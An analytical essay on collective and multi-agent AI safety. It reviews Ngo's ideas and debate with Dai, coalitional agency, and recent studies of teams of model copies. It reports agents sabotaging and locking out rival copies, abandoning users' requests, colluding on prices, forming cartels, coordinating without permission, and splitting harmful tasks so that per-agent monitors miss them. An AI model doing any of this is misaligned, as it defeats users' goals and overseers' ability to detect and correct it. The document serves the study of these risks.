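Those methods are less useful if copies fail because of what they tell each other. One copy might suggest a harmful plan that the others would never have thought of but are willing to carry out. Testing a copy alone would not reveal this. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, concludes from three recent cases that safety properties often fail to carry over from individual agents to groups. Failures of this second kind would give alignment researchers a reason to study collectives directly. Ngo's 2021 reply did not distinguish them from the first kind.

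A reader of the superintelligence chapter Ngo posted on 28 September 2020 had already asked for something like this distinction. The reader was willing to assume that AGIs would be collective rather than single, but wanted to know what difference that made to technical safety work. Judging by the exchange in January, Ngo had not yet found much difference.

### What would count as safer

Wei Dai, a frequent commenter on AI risk, had a more basic doubt about comparing the two types of AGI. In the comments on the May post, Dai asked whether "safer" meant less likely to cause an immediate catastrophe or more likely to lead to a specific good outcome, which Dai called a success story. One such outcome is an AGI that can safely do safety research at a human level or above.

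Ngo answered that his four comparisons define a safer AGI as one with less of the dangerous properties. He thought this definition could fail if reducing a property sometimes made an AI more dangerous, or if it didn't help until the reduction passed some threshold. He wasn't very worried about either possibility, because researchers understand properties such as goal-directedness too poorly to map the risks in that much detail.

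Dai, by contrast, thought AGI could turn out badly in many separate ways, so most kinds of AGI were probably unsafe, and at best a few specific designs were both feasible and safe. Some of those designs may well be strongly goal-directed. On this view, making an AGI a little less goal-directed is progress only if it brings people closer to one of the feasible and safe designs.

Ngo objected to the length of Dai's list, which had about thirty dangers. He thinks the weight an argument deserves follows something like a logistic curve, almost flat at first and then rising steeply. Because most arguments about the future are bad and rely on new concepts, he thinks a new one deserves little credence until someone has done serious work on its assumptions and on how it might be wrong. Most of the arguments on Dai's list had not received even one critical blog post, which Ngo considered about the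 lowest possible standard. He suspected that they seemed more credible because they were listed alongside the few that people had examined in detail.

To illustrate with invented numbers, if ten independent routes to disaster each have a 5% chance, the chance that at least one occurs is about 40%. If people have overrated each route tenfold, so that each has only a 0.5% chance, the combined chance is about 5%. Dai and Ngo could therefore agree about the logic and still reach opposite conclusions about how urgent the unexamined arguments are.

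Dai thought the burden of proof lay elsewhere, because civilisation's capacity to harm itself has grown with its power and superhuman AI will be more powerful than anything before it. Dai compared Ngo to someone before the nuclear age whose only concern was that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and who was content to build any bomb that couldn't. Dai also worried that humanity might survive but its values govern only a small part of the universe. Ngo wanted such large claims stated much more clearly. He said that someone a thousand years ago might have called progress in "metatheology" the most important task for the future, and that people today should be able to show that their own concepts are better than that.

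Dai suggested that AGIs would greatly increase economies of scale by making coordination much easier. Ngo doubted that this would matter much compared with differences in the AGIs' intelligence. He also thought people would resist the concentration of power, since giving all the resources to AGIs aligned with one person would effectively make that person a dictator.

Ngo's standard for how much weight an argument deserves applies to his own idea too. The 2020 post is short, introduces a new concept and makes four quick comparisons that don't favour either type of AGI. By that standard, it could justify further study of collectives but hardly a large shift of researchers towards them. To meet Dai's standard, the post would instead need to describe how a collective AGI could help bring about a good outcome, which it doesn't do.

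### A theory of agency for every scale

By 2025 Ngo had chosen a more abstract problem as the most fundamental part of his independent research. He wants a scale-free theory of intelligent agency, one that would apply equally to the parts of a mind, to a person, to a company and to a civilisation. His candidate is coalitional agency, in which an agent consists of smaller agents that compete and cooperate, and each of those consists of still smaller ones. Ngo acknowledges that the general idea is not new. Marvin Minsky's book *The Society of Mind* had the same premise in 1986. Ngo hopes to give the idea a precise mathematical form.

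The standard theory already explains what happens when agents combine. It describes a rational agent as an expected utility maximiser, which assigns a probability and a value to each possible outcome and picks the action with the highest average value. The economist John Harsanyi proved that, under reasonable-looking assumptions, a group of these agents that becomes one maximiser must value outcomes by a weighted average of its members' values.

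Ngo's counterexample is about cake. Alice and Bob each value an outcome by the number of cakes they get, and there are 10 to divide. If Alice gets a cakes and her weight is w, the combined agent's value is

U = w·a + (1 − w)(10 − a) = 10(1 − w) + (2w − 1)a

When w is more than a half, U rises with every cake that goes to Alice, so she gets all 10. When w is less than a half, Bob does. When it is exactly a half, the agent doesn't care who gets them, so the slightest outside incentive could decide. Alice and Bob might prefer to toss a coin, but a maximiser values a coin toss at the average of its two results, so it can never prefer the toss to both results. Whoever lost would also have a strong reason to break the agreement.

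Ngo would have the members of a coalition agree on a procedure that gives each of them the best result when they follow it honestly. For example, one person can cut a cake and the other choose the first piece. If Alice cuts it 60/40, Bob takes the larger piece, so she gets the most by cutting it evenly. Members could also vote, take charge of different kinds of decisions, or let one member choose who decides. He thinks they should bargain over procedures because nobody can list in advance every choice the coalition will face.

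One commenter replied that the cake example is unfair to simple aggregation. Agents who value every extra cake equally should be happy to give them all to whoever takes fewer resources to supply, provided that each had a good enough chance of being that person when they made the deal. And if each extra cake is worth less than the last, a weighted average can produce an even split. If Alice and Bob value cakes by the square root of the number they get, equal weights give them five each. Ngo accepted these points but answered that such a deal encourages both parties to lie beforehand about the resources they need, and the loser to back out later. This is a better argument than the cake example because it doesn't depend on unusual preferences. But it has less force for copies of one AGI, which may share a goal and be able to inspect each other's reasoning.

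*Coalitional agency*, which Ngo had written by August 2024, describes what the theory might mean for alignment. It treats an AI's goals as subagents that bargain with each other. If goals can protect themselves by bargaining, the AI may resist becoming an agent that pursues one simple goal at the expense of everything else. Safety measures might also help even when the AI could get around them. A part of the AI that sided with humans could gain influence over the other parts because it could warn people about them, even if it never did. Ngo calls all this speculative. Among other things, it assumes that parts of an AI can understand their own situation and that something makes them keep their agreements.

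Ngo's later accounts of coalitional agency describe one agent as made up of many. They share a theme with his 2020 post, which described many AIs as one system, but they don't refer to it. The later theory suggests how members with different goals could still act as one agent, which weakens his earlier hope that their differences would make a collective less goal-directed.

Few researchers work on questions like these. Shallow Review's *Aligning what?* groups Ngo's theory with efforts to align institutions, cultures, markets and the drives within a single AI, and estimates that the equivalent of five to ten full-time people work on the whole area. One commenter has questioned whether the theory would help anyone decide what to align AIs to, since the way agents tend to be organised need not be a good target.

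## What later studies of AI groups show

Ngo wrote about collective AGIs in 2020, before anyone could test his ideas on groups of broadly capable AIs. Researchers can now give a task to several copies of a language model and compare the result with that of one copy working alone. The copies are alike and each can do many kinds of work, so they come close to the members of the collectives Ngo described.

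### Teams of copies in business tasks

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. Most of these researchers work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They define an AI organisation as a team of language-model agents that have different roles, communicate and work towards a common goal. In the main experiments, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.1, and the agents differed only in their instructions and tools.

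The teams worked on 12 tasks in which the client's goal conflicted with ethical behaviour. Ten were for a consultancy team, which Shen and colleagues modelled on conduct that US agencies had punished, such as discriminatory lending and cheating on emissions tests. Managers, specialists and interns emailed one another, and a communication director wrote the final proposal. The other two were for a software team, in which a project manager divided the work among coders who approved each other's code. One software task was to recommend the 50 news articles that would attract the most views, from a collection in which fake stories tended to be more popular. The other was to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

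For the baseline, a single copy of the same model did the whole task. On consultancy tasks, it was given a list of the team's roles and told to simulate a discussion among them, so that role-playing alone couldn't explain any difference between it and the team. On software tasks, it got extra iterations because it had more to do.

Seven language models from different developers graded the proposals from 1 to 7. They scored usefulness on criteria from consulting competitions, such as how specific a plan was and how much money it would make. They scored ethics on eight criteria adapted from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published statement of how Claude should behave. For the software tasks, Shen and colleagues ran the finished programs instead of using graders. They measured views and fake articles in one task, and costs and missed sepsis cases in the other. They then converted all the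 scores to a scale from 0 to 1.

On average, consultancy teams scored 0.55 higher than single agents on usefulness and 0.48 lower on ethics. The differences were smaller in software, at 0.09 for usefulness and 0.14 for ethics on the news task, and 0.16 and 0.15 on the sepsis task. In a summary on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, Shen and colleagues describe a bank that wanted higher profits from consumer loans. The single agent refused to target vulnerable borrowers and suggested financial health programmes instead, scoring 0.1 for usefulness and 1.0 for ethics. The team scored 0.8 for usefulness and 0.35 for ethics. It proposed finding customers in poor postal districts, keeping them in debt with automatic refinancing offers and preparing paperwork to satisfy regulators.

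Single agents refused more often, and a refusal got the top ethics score. But when Shen and colleagues removed all refusals, the ethics gap between single agents and teams only fell from 2.92 points to 2.27 on the 1-to-7 scale. They also had people rate 74 proposals without knowing whether a team had written them. Single agents averaged 0.72 and teams 0.38. However, only one person, with no special training in ethics, rated each proposal.

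Shen and colleagues blame the way teams divide and coordinate their work. Agents with narrow jobs, such as web searches or financial projections, didn't consider whether the whole plan was ethical. Some agents with broader roles did object, but the other agents ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In one run of the news task, an agent promised in its documentation to minimise misinformation while another wrote code that ranked the most misleading stories first. Fake stories made up 88% of this team's recommendations, compared with 20% of the single agent's. That looks more like a mistake than a decision to sacrifice truth for views, and Shen and colleagues accept that some alignment failures come from poor coordination.

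The members fit Ngo's idea of a collective well, but he wanted to compare a collective with a single AGI of equal ability, and these teams were better than the single agent at giving clients what they asked for. Usefulness conflicted with ethics in the tasks, so a team that pursues the client's goal more effectively will tend to lose ethics points. The study therefore can't show that a group is less safe than an equally able individual. It does show that good behaviour by one copy of Opus 4.1 was a poor guide to how a team of copies would behave, which is a reason to test teams as well.

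### Copies that cooperate and copies that clash

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments that also used copies of one model. In one, 45 agents with identical instructions looked for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. They shared a forum, reviewed each other's findings and chose where to search. For comparison, Anthropic had independent agents search assigned parts of the code.

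With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinated agents found 266 flaws and the independent ones found 21. But the coordinated group also used more tokens, 27 million against 6.5 million, so it found about 10 flaws per million tokens, compared with about 3 for the independent agents. About half of the flaws the group found were outside the core code that the independent agents were limited to. Excluding those, the group found about 5 per million tokens, and Anthropic considers the two methods comparable. The two methods found only 12 of the same flaws, so using both would find more than using either alone.

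These agents closely match Ngo's copies, and some of them specialised without anyone assigning them roles. However, the result is only weak evidence that cooperation made them much more capable, because much of the difference came from where they could search. Anderson expects coordination to help more in real attacks, where working in parallel lets attackers do more before defenders respond.

Anthropic also gave three copies of a model conflicting goals. Each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. Over four hours, copies of every model tested began to assume the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged each other's work, and some locked their rivals out of the system.

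Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model, and the outcome depended heavily on the model. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, whereas most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or weren't settled. Some Mythos 5 runs reached a truce only after one copy had locked the others out. In several other Mythos 5 runs, the copies held a contest over which language ran fastest, and the losers abandoned what their users had asked them to do.

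This complicates the assumption that copies of one AGI will share a goal. Copies may start with the same dispositions, but a user's instructions can still put them in conflict. A company that runs many copies might prevent this partly by giving them compatible instructions and a way to ask a person for help.

Copies also tend to make the same choices. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. In another experiment, agents competing for a shared computer system sent it 2.4 million job requests, and it accepted 117.

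This matters for the earlier example of 1,000 copies that each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of sabotaging a task. If the copies act independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one will sabotage it, but practically no chance that all of them will. If they always act alike, the chance of any sabotage is 1 in 1,000, but when it happens all 1,000 copies take part. The expected number of saboteurs is one in both cases. Having copies check each other's work could help a great deal if they act independently, but would be useless if they always act alike.

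### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that one expensive training run can produce millions of instances, which also supports Ngo's argument about copying. But it covers a much wider range of groups than Ngo does. The agents may be narrow or general, and may come from different companies and serve people with opposing interests. It sorts the failures of such groups into three kinds.

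Miscoordination is when agents share a goal but fail to act together to achieve it. For example, Hammond and colleagues trained one language model on the American rule of moving right for emergency vehicles and another on an Indian rule of moving left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Anthropic found a subtler case when groups of four agents had to choose between two options and each agent knew something the others didn't. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other models 17–36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

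Conflict occurs when agents with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for some of them and no worse for the rest. Hammond and colleagues describe simulations in which language models shared a fishing lake, a pasture or the right to pollute. Even the most advanced models preserved the shared resource in only 54% of runs.

AI agents can cooperate in ways people don't want, such as by colluding on prices. In Anthropic's version of a pricing game, three to eight agents bought a product at the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched each other's prices by watching a public listings board.

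The most obvious risk for a collective of copies working for one company is miscoordination. Hammond and colleagues expect this to become less common as AIs get better at communicating and predicting each other. Conflict and collusion, however, may get worse as AIs become more capable. Collusion matters even to researchers who only want to align one AI, because many of their methods use a second AI to judge or challenge it, and these methods fail if the two AIs cooperate against the people relying on them. Hammond and colleagues say very few studies have examined how well these methods would withstand collusion.

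Hammond and colleagues also warn of emergent agency, in which a group has abilities or goals that none of its members has. A termite colony can build a mound that no single termite could. Similarly, an AI component that never looks far ahead and another that only evaluates situations can together learn to make long-term plans. Hammond and colleagues attribute a goal to a group when doing so helps predict what it will do. They imagine a social network whose moderation bots each try to increase engagement or remove unpopular posts, but together push users towards particular political views.

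This was the only risk in their report without a case study, and they knew of no example among advanced AI agents. In 2026, agents in separate test runs coordinated without permission during real security incidents, according to METR and Redwood Research (2026), Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) and Anderson. Coordination doesn't by itself show that a group has goals its members lack. The formal test of group agency that Hammond later helped develop could in principle settle such cases, but nobody has yet applied it to a large group of language models.

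Hammond and colleagues conclude that alignment is not enough, because even capable, aligned agents with very similar goals can cause a disaster together. They therefore want safety researchers to put more effort into cooperation. But they deliberately left the alignment of single systems out of their report, so they don't weigh research on it against research on cooperation.

### General ability from narrower agents

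In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind start from a group quite unlike Ngo's. They argue that general ability may first appear in a patchwork AGI, a network of agents with complementary skills, none of which is an AGI alone. In their example, an agent writing a financial report gets a second agent to find company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse them with code. They expect such networks because a cheap specialist is good enough for most tasks, so few customers will pay for the most powerful model every time. They name Drexler's CAIS as a precedent.

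Their main proposal is to have agents trade services in a controlled market, where people check outputs before they affect the outside world. Every agent would have an identity linked to a legal owner. Before taking on risky work, it would put down a deposit, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently. Fees would discourage agents from harming each other. For example, an agent that added text to a shared database would pay much more if 95% of the text repeated what was already there, because repetition makes everyone's searches slower and less accurate. If activity sped up dangerously, automatic circuit breakers could slow or halt the agents' transactions.

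The market rules would work alongside monitoring, regulation and safety standards for each agent. Monitoring software would look for clusters of agents that were quickly becoming more capable together, and trained people from several independent bodies could investigate and intervene. Tomašev and colleagues propose keeping the exact warning thresholds secret so that agents couldn't stay just below them.

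Some of these ideas work less well for the members of Ngo's collective AGI. Tomašev and colleagues would recognise a patchwork AGI by its ability to solve tasks in many fields that no member could solve alone. A collective AGI might be dangerous even if it could do nothing its members couldn't do alone, because each member is already general. A narrow agent registered as a data analyst may be unable to do much else, but an AGI in that role keeps its other abilities, so only limits on its access would restrict what it does. Copies inside one company would also share an owner and have little reason to buy services from each other.

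Other parts of the plan apply to both kinds of group. Tomašev and colleagues note that agents in a network may be copies of one model, and that interacting AGIs may need similar governance. Ngo's idea of cutting channels between members resembles their circuit breakers. Tomašev and colleagues want more alignment research on market design. Many of their proposed measures don't exist yet, and they concede that agents may produce more than people can check. Their argument for changing priorities is strongest for researchers who expect AGI to arrive as a patchwork.

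### How much work on single models can do

The best evidence for concentrating on single models comes from Shen and colleagues themselves. They repeated their experiments with Opus 4.5, a newer model that Anthropic had tested specifically for safe behaviour as an agent. To separate a general improvement from a change in how teams behave, they fitted the equation

score = β₁T + β₂N + β₃TN

with an adjustment for differences between the consultancy tasks. T is 1 for a team and 0 for a single agent, and N is 1 for the newer model and 0 for the older one. The gap between teams and single agents is then β₁ for Opus 4.1 and β₁ + β₃ for Opus 4.5. For ethics in the consultancy, β₁ was −0.483 and β₃ was +0.438, which leaves a gap of only −0.045.

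| Team score minus single-agent score | Usefulness, Opus 4.1 | Usefulness, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | +0.062 | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| News | +0.087 | +0.098 | −0.142 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis | +0.163 | +0.013 | −0.154 | −0.007 |

In two of the three settings, a better model nearly removed the problem without anyone redesigning the team. The teams also lost most of their advantage in usefulness, which makes sense if that advantage came largely from doing things a single agent wouldn't.

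Shen and colleagues varied the size, structure and connections of 90 consultancy teams and found that these had little effect on the gap. The share of agents instructed to ignore ethics mattered much more. The gap was large for Claude Sonnet 4 but didn't appear in every model. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone, so its developers would have found the problem without testing a team. Teams of GPT-5-mini were often less useful than a single agent because they couldn't format their emails correctly.

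Anderson gives another example of a group problem that was solved by changing how a single model was trained. In a simulated business competition, Claude agents lied and formed illegal cartels. Anthropic blamed training meant to improve the model's business skills and its resistance to hostile agents. When it left this training out of Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. Anderson also cites Papadopoulos and colleagues, who found that the spread of harmful ideas between agents is currently easy to limit, though he suspects that realistic spread may be hard to simulate. Tomašev and colleagues want to move beyond aligning individual agents, but they still require every agent in their market to be aligned.

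These results suggest that developers can fix many group failures by improving the model that every member runs on, which is especially practical for copies. But developers may not notice the failures. Anderson cites research showing that monitors which check each agent separately can miss a harmful task if the agents split it into harmless-looking parts. In the news task, moving to Opus 4.5 raised the ethics scores of single agents and teams by the same 0.213, so the gap between them did not change. Tests on single agents would have shown the improvement, but not that teams still recommended more misinformation than single agents did.
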